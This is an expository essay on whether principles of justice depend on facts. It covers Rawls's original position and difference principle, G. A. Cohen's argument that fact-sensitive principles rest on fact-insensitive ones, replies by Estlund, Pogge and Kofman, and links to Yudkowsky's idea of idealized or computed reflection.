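# Fact-Insensitive Principles and the Facts That Idealized Reflection May Use

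## Background: choosing principles in the light of facts

In political philosophy, a principle of justice is a general standard for how a society should share out rights, duties and benefits among its members. Philosophers disagree about how far these principles depend on facts, such as that people care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, that most goods are too scarce to satisfy everyone, and that institutions that seem good in theory sometimes fail in practice. Some hold that such facts help determine what justice is, while others hold that they determine only how much justice a society can achieve, and by what means.

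In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first edition 1971), John Rawls derived principles of justice from an imagined choice by people who know the general facts of human life but do not know who they are. In *Facts and principles* (2003), G. A. Cohen argued instead that whenever facts support a principle, they do so because of a deeper principle that rests on no facts. His book *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) presses the case against Rawls at length.

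### The original position

Rawls worked in the tradition of the social contract, in which Locke, Rousseau and Kant had judged political arrangements by asking whether free people could agree to them. The parties to Rawls's contract choose principles for what he calls the basic structure of society, meaning its constitution and its main economic and social institutions, rather than setting up a particular government. Their agreement is hypothetical. Rawls calls the imagined situation the original position, and anyone can enter it at any time by arguing for principles under its restrictions.

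The parties to the agreement are equals, and they are rational in roughly the economist's sense, meaning that they take effective means to their ends. They are also "mutually disinterested", so each tries to advance their own aims and none sets out to help or harm the others. A person's aims may include the good of other people, so mutual disinterest does not make the parties egoists. In Rawls's later writings, the parties represent citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares them to trustees, who would fail in their duty if they gave up a client's interests out of kindness to someone else's client.

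Behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the parties do not know their own class, wealth, talents, intelligence or strength. They do not know their religion, their idea of a good life, or whether they are cautious or fond of risk. They also do not know the particulars of their society, such as how rich it is, or which generation they belong to. Rawls's reason is that someone who knew he was wealthy might find it rational to propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, while someone who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. A person's own wealth has no bearing on whether such taxes are just, so the parties must choose without knowing it.

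The parties do not know their own aims, so they need another way to compare principles. Rawls has them assume that they want more rather than less of the "primary social goods": rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. These goods are useful for almost any plan of life.

The parties do know general facts. They understand politics and economic theory, how societies organize themselves, and the laws of human psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds biology, including evolutionary theory, and the standard theory of supply and demand. Rawls puts no limit on such general information, but other things equal, he prefers a public conception of justice that rests on simpler general facts, because citizens should be able to follow its grounds.

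Rawls gives an example of how such a fact affects the choice. Suppose that, given the laws of moral psychology, people who lived under institutions that fully satisfied some set of principles would still never come to want to act on those principles. The parties would count this against the principles, because a society that adopted them would be unstable. This objection depends on human psychology and might not apply to creatures with a different psychology.

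The parties also know one fact about their own society, that it meets what Rawls, following Hume, calls the circumstances of justice. Many people of roughly similar powers live side by side, and each is vulnerable to the combined force of the rest. Resources are moderately scarce, so cooperation is worthwhile but never yields enough to meet every demand. People have different plans of life and make conflicting claims. Their knowledge is incomplete and their judgment is prone to bias, partly through moral faults such as selfishness but largely, Rawls thinks, because such limits are a normal part of human life. Without these conditions there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage in a world without danger.

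Compliance is treated differently again, because the parties work out the consequences of each set of principles on the assumption that everybody will obey it. Estlund (2016), in *G. A. Cohen's critique of the original position*, calls this assumption clearly contrary to fact, and Rawls would not have denied it. He thought that theorists should ask what a perfectly just society would be like before turning to crime, unjust regimes and compensation, though he admitted that those are the urgent problems. The parties must still consider how hard it would be, psychologically, to live by each set of principles, because they may not sign an agreement that they know they could keep only with great difficulty.

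Rawls also treats envy in two steps. He knows that people feel it, but he first derives the principles for parties who do not, then checks whether a society built on those principles would produce enough envy to undermine itself. So Rawls may let the parties in the original position know and use a true fact about people, or he may set it aside while they choose and use it later to test their principles.

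### The two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives every person the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the vote. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions that everyone has a fair chance to reach and they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The later essay *Justice As Fairness* keeps the second principle much the same. Liberty takes priority, so a society that can secure the basic liberties may not trade them for wealth.

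The last part of the second principle, on the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, is the difference principle. It is the part that matters most for the dispute with Cohen. The following example illustrates its effect with invented figures for each person's share of income and wealth. It compares three ways of organizing an economy that do equally well on liberty and opportunity, in a population divided into two groups of equal size.

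| Scheme | Worse-off group | Better-off group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 30 | 21 |
| C | 11 | 60 | 35.5 |

The difference principle selects B. Scheme A is equal, but everyone has less under it than under B. Scheme C produces far more in total but leaves the worse-off group with 11 instead of the 12 they would have under B.

Rawls describes how the parties might reach the difference principle. None of them can expect more than an equal share or has any reason to accept less, so they begin with equal division. Then they notice that some inequalities, perhaps by covering training costs or meeting the needs of organization, would leave everybody better off than equality does. Since they feel no envy, they have no reason to refuse these inequalities. But because equality is the starting point, those who would gain least have something like a veto, and anyone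 with a larger share must be able to justify it to them.

Rawls also compares this reasoning to the "maximin" rule for choices under uncertainty, by which a chooser takes the option whose worst outcome is best. He thinks the rule makes sense only when the chooser has no basis for estimating probabilities, cares little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and has other options that could end intolerably. The original position comes close to meeting all three conditions. It meets the first because the veil removes any information about how likely the chooser is to occupy each place in society.

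A small change to the set-up gives a different principle. Suppose a party with no special aversion to risk assumes they are equally likely to occupy any place in society. If the n members of a society have levels of well-being u₁ to uₙ, the party's expected level is (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, which is the average. If the figures in the table are read as levels of well-being, that party picks C. The economist John Harsanyi argued along these lines that rational choosers would adopt the principle of average utility, on which a society should maximize average well-being. Rawls replied that the parties have no objective ground for assuming equal chances. Both principles come from much the same imagined choice, but with different rules for handling missing information.

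Facts about economies also support the difference principle more directly. One objection to the principle is that the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars should hardly depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. Rawls replies in part that such cases do not arise. Given how people are motivated, he expects the supply of trained talent to grow and large gaps to shrink in a competitive economy with open careers. He sees nothing wrong with relying on economics and psychology in this way, provided that the premises are true and general enough. Anyone who demanded principles that hold in every possible world would be studying what he calls the "ethics of creation", the reflections of a deity choosing which world to make. Parties who knew nothing about themselves or their world would have no definite problem to solve.

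Rawls thought theories could differ in how much they rely on facts. Utilitarians judge institutions by the total or average happiness they produce. When critics object that this standard might justify slavery, utilitarians typically reply that in the real world it never would. Rawls preferred to write equal liberty into the principles themselves, so that its protection would not depend on a calculation that might favor violating it.

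### Constructivism and reflective equilibrium

Constructivism is the view that principles are valid because a suitable procedure of choice or reasoning would select them. Estlund explains its appeal with the example of friends who cannot agree on a restaurant for dinner. They may still agree to talk it over and vote, and the vote gives them an answer they have some reason to accept. Estlund reads the original position as a hypothetical procedure of this kind for disputes about justice. Ronzoni and Valentini, in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, stress a further attraction for Rawls, who wanted a theory of how societies ought to be arranged that would not have to settle what moral values are or whether moral facts exist independently of us. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)*, reports that Cohen describes the approach more narrowly, as a procedure for selecting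 the rules that are to govern our common social life.

Rawls justifies the procedure itself through reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting general principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. Some convictions serve as provisional fixed points, for example that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. Others, such as views about the right distribution of wealth, are much less secure. The theorist describes the original position using conditions that seem reasonable, works out which principles follow, and compares them with these convictions. If they clash, the theorist can change the description or revise the convictions. Even the fixed points are open to revision, and a later argument can upset the equilibrium.

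Rawls and his readers therefore use their own reflection to decide which facts the parties may reason from, and the parties have no say in it. Rawls openly writes, "We want to define the original position so that we get the desired solution." He means that each condition should be one we accept, or could come to accept, and that the principles that follow from it are part of the evidence about whether we should accept it.

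### Idealized reflection and computed reflection

People use a looser version of the same method in ordinary life. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives an example. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, so you bring that because you think your friend would want it if they knew what was in the refrigerator. You have taken your friend's actual desires, added a fact, and worked out what they would then want.

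Idealized reflection is how a person or group would think about their values under improved conditions, such as more knowledge and more time. The lemonade example involves only one missing fact and no change of values. In the version of idealized reflection that Arbital credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, the person knows more, considers more arguments, and understands and controls themselves better. In one of Arbital's examples, someone wants to outlaw green shoes and believes they are acting purely out of goodness of heart. They change their mind when they see from a record of their emotions that they feel a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

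Computed reflection is idealized reflection specified exactly enough that someone could, in principle, calculate or predict its result. Arbital describes what is right as the output of a logical function that starts from a person's present way of making decisions and extends it in the directions just mentioned. Nobody can run this function, and the interest in stating it exactly comes largely from work on artificial intelligence, where a designer who wants a machine to act on people's considered values cannot just tell it to do what is "right". Arbital lists reflective equilibrium among the idea's closest academic ancestors.

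Rawls had doubts about an earlier, similar proposal. In 1926, R. B. Perry had proposed that the right policy is the one people would agree on through reflection if they had full knowledge and cared about one another's interests. Rawls objected that Perry never said precisely enough what such people would agree on, and that no conclusions follow without a far more elaborate account. His own remedy was to give the parties less information, whereas Yudkowsky's version gives the reflecting person more. Each has the general form P = f(F, A), where a procedure f takes some facts F and some starting attitudes A and returns principles P or, in simpler cases, a decision about drinks. The designer must choose the first inputs, because the procedure cannot choose them itself.

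The designer must decide how to use each fact as well as which facts to include. In the case of the green shoes, if the designer supplies the person's bitterness as information about their psychology, the person can examine and disown it. If the designer holds it constant, as a trait that any improved version of the person must keep, the wish for a ban may survive however much else they learn. Facts about whole societies raise the same difficulty. Suppose that talented people today will do certain demanding jobs only for high pay. Rawls's parties know facts of this kind and allow unequal incomes partly because of them. A group reflecting on its values could treat this fact as a permanent condition of social life. It could also treat it as a description of how people behave now, which its members may use in making plans while asking whether they should keep behaving that way.

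## Cohen's argument, premise by premise

Rawls's parties permit unequal incomes partly because talented people will do certain jobs only for high pay. Cohen asks why a fact like that should count in favor of any principle. His answer, which he revised for chapter 6 of *Rescuing Justice and Equality*, rests on two definitions and three premises.

### Principles, facts and grounds

*Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (Mandle 2009) quotes Cohen's definitions of "principle" and "fact". A principle is any general directive about how agents ought, or ought not, to act. A fact is any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. Cohen adds the proviso "if any principles are truths" because he does not want to assume that principles can be true or false.

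"Keep your promises" is a principle in this sense, and it is a fact that breaking promises upsets other people's plans. Cohen's category of facts is wide enough to include the laws of psychology, the price of bread, and some statements that sound like ethics. Ypi (2012) points out in *Facts, Principles and the Third Man* that "pain is bad" counts as a fact by this definition, because it doesn't tell anyone what to do. Some philosophers use the phrase "moral facts" for true moral principles, but Cohen leaves that usage aside.

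A ground of a principle is what makes the principle hold. Cohen sometimes writes that a principle "responds to" a fact and sometimes that it "reflects" the fact, and Mandle takes both phrases to mean the same thing. A person holds a fact-sensitive principle partly because of certain facts, so denying those facts would remove some of its support. The support for a fact-insensitive principle does not depend on any fact. Cohen concludes that "every fact-sensitive principle reflects a fact-insensitive principle". Bertram (2003) explains in *Cohen on facts and principles* that Cohen is not describing how people acquire their principles, a process in which facts play a large part.

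### Why a fact supports a principle

Cohen's first premise is that whenever a fact F supports a principle P, something explains why F gives anyone a reason to endorse P. He derives this from the more general claim that there is always an explanation of why a ground grounds what it grounds. He calls the general claim self-evidently true and gives no further argument, but the premise requires very little. Ypi notes that at this stage Cohen even allows the explanation to be empty, as it would be if F and P were the same proposition.

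The premise concerns only facts that support principles. Facts may also seem to rule principles out, because people often invoke "ought implies can" to reject a demand that nobody could meet. Rossi (2015), in *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, reports Cohen's reply that excluding one principle does not ground any other. Cohen adds that someone who gives up "one ought to do A" only because A is impossible still accepts a different principle, that one ought to do A if it is possible. The impossibility of A is no reason to give up this second principle.

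Cohen's second premise is that the explanation of why F supports P always invokes or implies a more ultimate principle, which a person would still hold if they denied F. A person can test this in a particular case by imagining that F is false and asking which of their principles would lose support. Instead of arguing for the premise, Cohen challenges anyone who disagrees to give a credible and satisfying explanation of why some fact supports some principle without bringing in a more ultimate principle.

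Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, finds Cohen's reasons for both premises less than compelling and, following David Miller, suggests a better one, which is that a fact by itself does not entail a principle. Suppose you think selfish people should try to overcome their selfishness because a selfish character makes it infeasible to maximize utility. That fact implies nothing about what selfish people should do until you add a premise such as "people should maximize utility". Another plain fact would not fill the gap, because the missing premise has to connect the first fact to how people should act.

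Cohen was wary of putting the point in terms of logic. He wanted to distinguish his argument from a story by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds a premise saying that it follows. The tortoise then makes the same demand of the longer argument, and so on without end. Bertram quotes Cohen's reply that he is asking what makes grounds justify, not what makes inferences valid, and that his claim about the answer is not "a move demanded by logic".

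Johannsen's version does make it a demand of logic, though a more sensible one than the tortoise's, since the argument about selfishness is invalid until someone adds the missing premise. But a valid argument may explain very little. Adding "if selfishness makes it infeasible to maximize utility, selfish people should try to overcome it" would also fill the gap, but it wouldn't explain why utility matters. Cohen therefore still needs his challenge, because logic guarantees a further principle but not a deeper one. Several critics have focused on this difference.

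### Promises, projects and happiness

Cohen's example begins with someone who believes that we should keep our promises. When a questioner asks her why, she cites the fact that people can successfully pursue their projects only when others keep their promises to them. A couple planning a wedding, for instance, rely on the word of the caterer and the band. The questioner then asks why this fact is a reason to keep promises, and she answers that we should help people to pursue their projects.

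Now suppose she was wrong about the fact, and people's projects would go equally well whether or not anyone kept promises. She would lose her reason for keeping promises and would have to find other ways of helping people pursue their projects. She would still think that we should help them, because that belief did not depend on what promises do.

It may depend on something else. Perhaps she thinks we should help people with their projects because people can be happy only if they can pursue projects of their own. If the questioner asks why that matters, she may say that we should promote people's happiness. If people turned out to be just as happy without projects, she would lose this reason for helping them with projects, but she would have no less reason to promote their happiness. In the passage that Ronzoni and Valentini quote, Cohen writes only that it is "possible" that no fact grounds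 this last principle. If she has no fact to offer for it, she has reached a fact-insensitive principle.

| Principle | Fact she cites in its support | Why that fact counts |
|---|---|---|
| P: Keep promises | F: People can pursue their projects only if others keep promises to them | P1 |
| P1: Help people to pursue their projects | F1: People can be happy only if they can pursue their own projects | P2 |
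| P2: Promote people's happiness | Perhaps none | The question does not arise |

The support runs from the bottom of the table to the top. P2 and F1 together support P1, and P1 and F together support P. Her belief in keeping promises therefore depends on both facts, including one about happiness that she did not mention when she first gave her reason. If either fact is false, this line of support for P fails. P2 is the only principle in the table that does not depend on either fact.

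Kofman (2012), in *How Insensitive*, gives the example a different last step. His speaker thinks we should help people pursue their projects because doing so shows respect for rational beings, who can form a plan of life and follow it. His deepest principle is that we should respect such beings. He and Cohen's speaker agree about promises and projects, and they might never notice a difference until they met people who would be happier if someone else ran their lives. Cohen's speaker would then lose her reason for helping those people pursue their own projects, while Kofman's would still have his. Cohen's argument implies that each speaker has some principle at the end of the chain, but it does not establish which principle is right.

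Many chains are shorter. Kofman recalls an example from a lecture Cohen gave in Oxford around 2003: you should turn off the lights when you leave a room, because lighting empty rooms wastes electricity, and waste is wrong. A person could believe waste is wrong even in a world where nobody wasted anything. Kofman reports that Cohen expected any such chain to end within a few steps, "say five".

Cohen puts the same question to Rawls, who had replied to critics of the difference principle that large inequalities would tend to shrink in a competitive economy. On Kofman's account, Cohen argues that this reply can reassure us only if excessive inequalities are wrong. The difference principle alone does not imply that they are, because it permits any inequality necessary to benefit the worst-off, however large. Cohen concludes that Rawls was relying on a further principle about equality, which explains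 why facts about competitive markets matter.

This seems right as a comment on Rawls's reply, but Kofman adds that while the principle about equality does not depend on those facts about markets, it may well depend on others. Perhaps people ought to treat one another as equals because of what human beings are like.

### Hitting and hurting

Estlund gives a simpler example. Hitting another person is wrong, except in special conditions, partly because hitting people tends to hurt or injure them. That tendency is a fact of physics and physiology, and it counts against hitting only because it is normally wrong to hurt people. If hitting did not hurt, it would be less wrong and perhaps permissible, but hurting people would be just as wrong. We would take less interest in the morality of hitting in such a world. Estlund sets this aside because he is asking which things are right and wrong, and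 a principle can be correct even if it is of little interest to anyone. He calls the step from a principle to the deeper one that explains it "unearthing".

So the principle against hurting people does not depend on the fact that hitting hurts, but it could still depend on some other fact. Estlund cannot think of a plausible candidate, but Ypi imagines someone who holds that people should not harm each other because harm causes pain, and pain is bad. Because Cohen counts "pain is bad" as a fact, he could again ask why that fact bears on what we should do. The answer would presumably be a principle, perhaps that we should not bring about what is bad.

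Estlund distinguishes two claims that are easy to run together here:

- The relative claim is that whenever a principle depends on certain facts, it has a deeper ground in a principle free of those facts.
- The ultimate claim is that any principle that depends on facts rests in the end, directly or through others, on a principle free of all facts.

The two premises described so far establish only the relative claim. To see why, suppose that the table about promises had no last row. P rests on F and P1, P1 rests on F1 and P2, P2 rests on F2 and P3, and so on without end. For each fact in this series there is a deeper principle that explains why it counts and does not depend on it, so the relative claim is true of the whole series. But every principle in the series rests on some fact, and the ultimate claim is false. (The series could not avoid an ending by going round in a circle, because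 each explanation has to appeal to a more ultimate principle, and two principles cannot each be more ultimate than the other.)

The relative claim is enough for one of Cohen's purposes. If Rawls's two principles depend on facts about human life, and a deeper principle explains why those facts matter, then the two principles are not the fundamental principles of justice. But Cohen also holds that the fundamental principles of justice depend on no facts, and he needs the ultimate claim to show that.

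### Why the series must end

Cohen therefore adds a third premise, that the series of ever deeper principles cannot go on for ever. He finds it implausible that a credible interrogation could continue indefinitely, and he invites anyone who doubts this to construct one. An endless series would require "something like an infinite nesting of principles", and he thinks few people will believe that there are so many. It would also need an endless supply of facts, since each deeper principle must still hold if the facts cited earlier in the questioning are denied, and so no fact could be used twice.

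Cohen's remaining reason is that someone who had to keep giving reasons forever would not know why she holds her principles. His thesis covers only people who have "a clear grasp" of what their principles are and why they hold them. Johannsen explains this restriction by saying that Cohen wants to know which of a person's beliefs explain her belief in a principle. If her reasons formed an infinite regress, there would be no such explanation.

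These reasons support Cohen's conclusion much better as a claim about people's convictions than as a claim about moral truth. Bertram quotes Cohen as saying that the conclusion holds both of the structure of a person's principled beliefs and of "the structure of the objective truth about principles". The appeal to a clear grasp works well for a person's beliefs, because the thesis does not cover anyone whose reasons never end. It helps little with the objective truth about principles, if there is one, because that truth might have a structure that nobody could fully grasp. There Cohen has to rely on the implausibility of an endless series.

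Even as a claim about convictions, it has an unresolved problem. Ypi observes that Cohen elsewhere concedes that a critic might accept all three premises but reject the requirement of a clear grasp. This is odd if the third premise needs that requirement. She also argues that his own assumptions lead to an infinite regress.

### How far the argument reaches

Ronzoni and Valentini stress that the thesis is conditional. If any facts support any principles, then fact-insensitive principles account for that support. Someone could avoid this conclusion by denying that facts ever support principles, but that would hardly help a defender of fact-dependent morality, because every principle held by someone who denied this would be fact-insensitive. So anyone who holds at least one principle and has a clear grasp of their principles has a fact-insensitive principle, whether or not facts ever support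 principles.

For Cohen, a person has a clear grasp of why she holds a principle if she knows what she takes its grounds to be, even if she doesn't know what caused her to hold it. A strict upbringing might cause someone to believe in keeping promises without being any part of her case for it. She also doesn't need to have every step ready. Johannsen allows for reasons that a person has never put into words but that an interrogator could bring to light. Kofman, drawing on correspondence with Cohen, says you can know that it is wrong to hurt your acquaintances without knowing the principle that explains why, just as you can know that a switch turns on the light without knowing that electricity is involved.

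In some cases it is doubtful that anyone has the clear grasp Cohen asks for. Mandle quotes Cohen's admission that one such case is "bewildering". It concerns creatures who resemble human adults but whose whole lives last twenty-four hours, and Cohen found it hard to say which principles we would hold about them. A principle that depends on no facts presumably applies to such beings too, if it applies to anyone. Most of us have no settled view about them, so we may not know our deepest principles as well as the example about promises suggests.

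The principles that Cohen's questioning uncovers do not have to be correct. Johannsen borrows Robert Jubb's example of someone who thinks that everyone under six feet tall should be killed because they are all evil. The principle that everyone who is evil should be killed connects this reason to the conclusion. Cohen's questioning would uncover that principle just as it uncovers the promise-keeper's concern for happiness.

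Cohen also says little about what justifies the principles at the end of a chain. He denies that facts can justify them but leaves open whether something else can. Mandle lists some of the possibilities, including that ultimate principles are self-evidently true and that they need no grounds. One fact-insensitive principle might also justify another. Johannsen points out in *On the Theoretical Significance of G.A. Cohen's Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* that Cohen's argument, if it works, shows that all fundamental principles are fact-insensitive but does not rule out fact-insensitive principles that are not fundamental.

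The argument also applies to idealized reflection. Suppose someone defends a principle by saying that people would endorse it if they knew more and had longer to think. In a comment under his own post, Mandle notes that what we would be disposed to do in idealized circumstances is, by Cohen's definition, a fact. Cohen can therefore ask why this fact supports the principle. A natural answer is that people ought to live by whatever they would endorse after such reflection. This is a further principle, and it would still hold if the reflection led somewhere quite different from where its defender expected. The reflection may select every other principle a person lives by, but it cannot get its authority from the fact that it selects them.

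Cohen tries to stay out of the dispute over whether moral claims describe something real, which he jokingly calls the "a-little-bit-of-realism-here-not-so-much-realism-there" controversy, in a phrase quoted by Ronzoni and Valentini. He believes that there are true principles, but he regards this as separate from his thesis. Bertram thinks the thesis will trouble few philosophers who take moral principles to be expressions of attitude. Those who believe in objective moral truth have more to accept, since the thesis implies that some of it holds whatever the facts are. Bertram adds that the thesis also matters less to moral particularists, who deny that moral judgment consists in applying general principles.

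Cohen does not extend this neutrality to constructivists. As he describes them, they hold that all sound principles are fact-sensitive, because facts help determine what their procedure selects. If the ultimate claim is true, some sound principles are not fact-sensitive. Rawls's defenders have mostly granted that some principle must lie behind the original position, but they dispute what sort of principle it is and whether Rawls needed to deny that there is one.

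## How a principle can be independent of facts and still use them

A principle's support can depend on no facts even though people need facts to apply it. For example, nobody could follow the principle that we should promote people's happiness without knowing a good deal about what makes people happy. Estlund separates two relations that are easy to confuse. A principle rests on facts if they help to ground it, and it operates on facts if what it requires varies with them. The principle against hurting people doesn't rest on the fact that hitting hurts, but it does operate on that fact, since it forbids hitting in our world and would allow it in a world where a punch felt like a light breeze.

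Estlund holds that every normative principle operates on facts, because every principle gives some facts moral significance. If so, nobody can object to Rawls's original position merely because its results vary with the facts of human life. Cohen's objection to those results must be that the original position operates on the wrong facts, or on the right facts in the wrong way. Whether Rawls's principles rest on something deeper is a separate question, so Cohen could be right about one and wrong about the other.

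Thomas Pogge, a Rawlsian, draws a similar line in *Cohen to the Rescue!* (2008). He calls a principle internally fact-sensitive if its content refers to facts, and externally fact-sensitive if it applies only when some other fact holds. "In a shortage, share food equally" is internally fact-sensitive because it refers to a shortage. "Share food equally" is externally fact-sensitive if it is put forward only for societies that are short of food. Both principles call for the same conduct everywhere. Kofman reports that Pogge calls the step from the external form to the internal one "internalising". Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept fundamental principles that are internally fact-sensitive.

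Pogge's distinction doesn't quite match Estlund's. The principle "Promote people's happiness" mentions no facts about what makes people happy, but what it requires depends on those facts. And a principle of equal sharing may apply only when there is a shortage, without the shortage being part of the reason equal sharing is right.

### Principles as functions

To put Estlund's distinction in notation, let f be a complete description of the facts, or "factual state", and let f* be the actual one. (In the earlier formula for reflection, f stood for a procedure.) A fact-insensitive principle is a function p that assigns a directive p(f) to every factual state f. The fact-sensitive principle that people live by is p(f*), its value at the actual state.

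Cohen's example about promises shows how this works. Let p be the principle that we should help people to pursue their projects. Cohen imagines his speaker coming to believe that facing broken promises builds character and so makes people better at pursuing their projects (quoted in da Costa 2024, *Rescuing the Fact-Insensitivity Thesis*). The last row of the table shows what p would then require.

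| Factual state | What p requires about promises |
|---|---|
| f*: People can pursue their projects only if others keep promises to them | Keep promises |
| f₁: Projects go equally well whether or not anyone keeps promises | Nothing in particular |
| f₂: Facing broken promises makes people better at pursuing their projects | Keep promises less strictly, or not at all |

Moving from one row to another changes the directive but does not change p. In Estlund's terms, p operates on facts because its value varies with f. It would also rest on facts if some fact helped to make p, rather than some other function, the right one. Mandle thinks it is confusing to say that facts justify principles, and prefers to ask what justifies a principle when a certain fact obtains. In this notation, the answer is that p yields that principle given that fact.

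Yudkowsky's essay *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012) describes fairness in much the same way. Three people find a pie at the same moment, in territory nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks a fair division would take equal account of everyone's ideas about fairness. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy. Nobody worked for the pie, so fairness in this case is the mathematical procedure of dividing it into equal parts. This procedure is a logical function that gives each person a third when "run over physical reality". If there had been a fourth person, the same function would have given each a quarter. Yudkowsky rejects Xannon's proposal as circular, like defining numbers as whatever anyone thinks is a number.

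The essay mentions neither Cohen nor Rawls. Arbital's list of academic antecedents for Yudkowsky's wider theory also omits Cohen, so Yudkowsky probably reached the idea independently of this debate. Cohen's and Yudkowsky's arguments can both be linked to Plato's *Euthyphro*, which asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious or the other way round. Estlund compares Cohen's argument to the dialogue. If murder is wrong because God forbids it, then a deeper principle, that it is wrong to disobey God, holds whatever God happens to forbid. Yudkowsky draws the lesson from the dialogue that no change to the physical state of the world could make it good to slaughter babies, and concludes that what is right is a logical matter rather than a physical one.

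His account also separates several ways in which people can disagree about what is fair:

- They may agree on the function and the facts, but one of them makes a mistake in working out the answer.
- They may apply the same function to different beliefs about the world. Someone might think there are two pies, or that Zaire has no experiences and so doesn't count.
- They may use the word "fair" for different functions, in which case Yudkowsky thinks they simply want different things.

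It can be hard to tell which kind of disagreement two people have. Cohen thinks each of us has a right to be something other than "an engine for the welfare of other people", whereas Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. Kofman takes this to be a dispute about facts, because the right would not be justified for people who could not form an idea of their own good. That reading may be too generous to Aristotle, since two people could agree about who has this capacity and still disagree about whom it is permissible to enslave, in which case they would disagree about p.

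### The triviality objection

The notation also makes fact-insensitive principles seem too easy to find. Suppose someone holds a principle P because of a fact F. She must also accept "if F, then P", and she could still accept it if she discovered that F was false. If F includes every fact that supports P, the conditional depends on none of them. Any fact-sensitive principle can be rewritten this way. Pogge and Kofman both make this point, and Kofman says he wrote his paper before he saw Pogge's.

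Kofman argues that Rawls could restate his view as the claim that if the conditions of human life are as we know them, societies ought to follow his two principles. Cohen would have to agree that this conditional is true whether or not those conditions hold. Rawls could adopt the new wording "with a shrug toward pedantry", and his theory's recommendations would stay the same. The same is true of the "unearthed" principle that Estlund offers on Rawls's behalf, which endorses whatever the parties in the original position would choose.

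We can write a principle as a fixed function from facts to directives even if the facts determine which function is right. Suppose that in each state f the right function is p_f. We can define a new function q by q(f) = p_f(f), which gives the same directive as p_f in each state f but does not itself vary with the state. So we can always rewrite a principle that rests on facts as one that only takes them as input. We therefore can't infer from the existence of such a function whether facts ground the principle.

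Kofman thinks Cohen fails to distinguish several features of fact-insensitive principles. Anyone who accepts a principle P because of a fact F is committed to such a principle, perhaps without having thought of it, and can consistently affirm it while denying F. The conditional "if F, then P" has both features, but a claim can easily have them. For example, anyone who accepts P is also committed to "P or P". Cohen also needs the fact-insensitive principle to explain why F supports P, and this doesn't follow from the other two features.

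Kofman gives the example of George, who ought to visit his mother in the hospital. We can turn this into a universal principle that anyone identical to George and in the same situation ought to visit their mother. The principle would hold even if George did not exist, but it adds nothing to the case for going. It would be much more helpful to say what about his relationship with his mother, her illness and his ability to help her gives him a reason to visit.

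A larger example shows how little it takes for something to be a function. Suppose ten people would each either gain or lose the same amount if you kept a certain promise. That makes ten yes-or-no facts and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. Now imagine a table that lists a verdict for each case: keep the promise, break it, or do as you like. The table is a function from factual states to directives, and it does not depend on which case is the actual one. But it doesn't explain any of its verdicts, such as why you should keep the promise in case 417. Even a table filled in by rolling a die would be just as independent of the facts.

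Under the rule "do whatever benefits more people than it harms", you should keep the promise in the 386 cases where more people gain than lose and break it in the 386 where more people lose. In the remaining 252, where five gain and five lose, you may do either. The rule is crude, but it gives a reason for every verdict. It also covers an eleventh person, for whom the table would need another 1,024 rows.

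However, a rule can be short without explaining anything. "Keep the promise if an odd number of people would gain, and otherwise break it" is about as short and divides the table into two halves of 512, but nobody can see why it should matter whether the number is odd.

A principle can be conditional without being trivial. David Miller suggested that Cohen's thesis is trivial unless ultimate principles are unconditional in form. Kofman replies that "help the needy" is logically equivalent to "if someone is needy, you should help them", so a rule against conditionals would exclude nothing of substance. A principle is trivial if it does nothing to explain why the relevant fact counts.

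### What the demand for an explanation achieves

Cohen's best reply is that his second premise already requires a more ultimate principle that explains why F supports P, not just one that would survive the denial of F. "If F, then P" only repeats that F supports P, so Cohen can agree with Kofman about George and the table of 1,024 verdicts without giving up the premise. In Cohen's own example, "help people to pursue their projects" is more than a rewording of the duty to keep promises, because it is also a reason to lend your neighbor a ladder. Kofman accepts that a more general principle of this sort has explanatory force.

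Cohen doesn't say in general what makes an explanation good. Da Costa, who defends him in a doctoral thesis, borrows an answer from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. Kitcher holds that explaining is unifying, so the best explanations derive as much as possible of what we accept from as few patterns of argument as possible. A pattern is also better if it restricts what we can put into it. The thesis gives an example of a poor pattern that amounts to "F; if F, then P; so P", which is poor because almost anything can take the place of F.

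This example applies well to the table, though Da Costa does not use it to answer Kofman. The table needs a separate conditional for each of its 1,024 cases, while the rule about benefits and harms covers them all. Kitcher's view also deals with the rule about odd numbers, since we do not accept that rule's verdicts.

But Da Costa's own pattern for Cohen's argument seems too loose. It is roughly this: if an act has a certain feature, you ought to do it; keeping promises has that feature; so you ought to keep promises. The pattern allows any feature, including that of keeping a promise in a world where people's projects depend on promises, which would bring back the empty conditional. To exclude that conditional, we need a view about which features of an act are worth caring about, and the pattern doesn't include one.

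So the demand for an explanation keeps Cohen's premise from being trivial, but it also makes the premise harder to defend. We can always state a conditional, but there may be no principle that explains it. Kofman argues that once we have described the relevant facts as generally as we can, any further principle either restates them as hypothetical or is a platitude. Suppose people ought to treat one another as equals because they can form and carry out plans for their lives. Cohen would say that this rests on a principle about any beings with that capacity, whether or not such beings exist. Kofman thinks this principle merely turns an actual fact into a hypothetical one.

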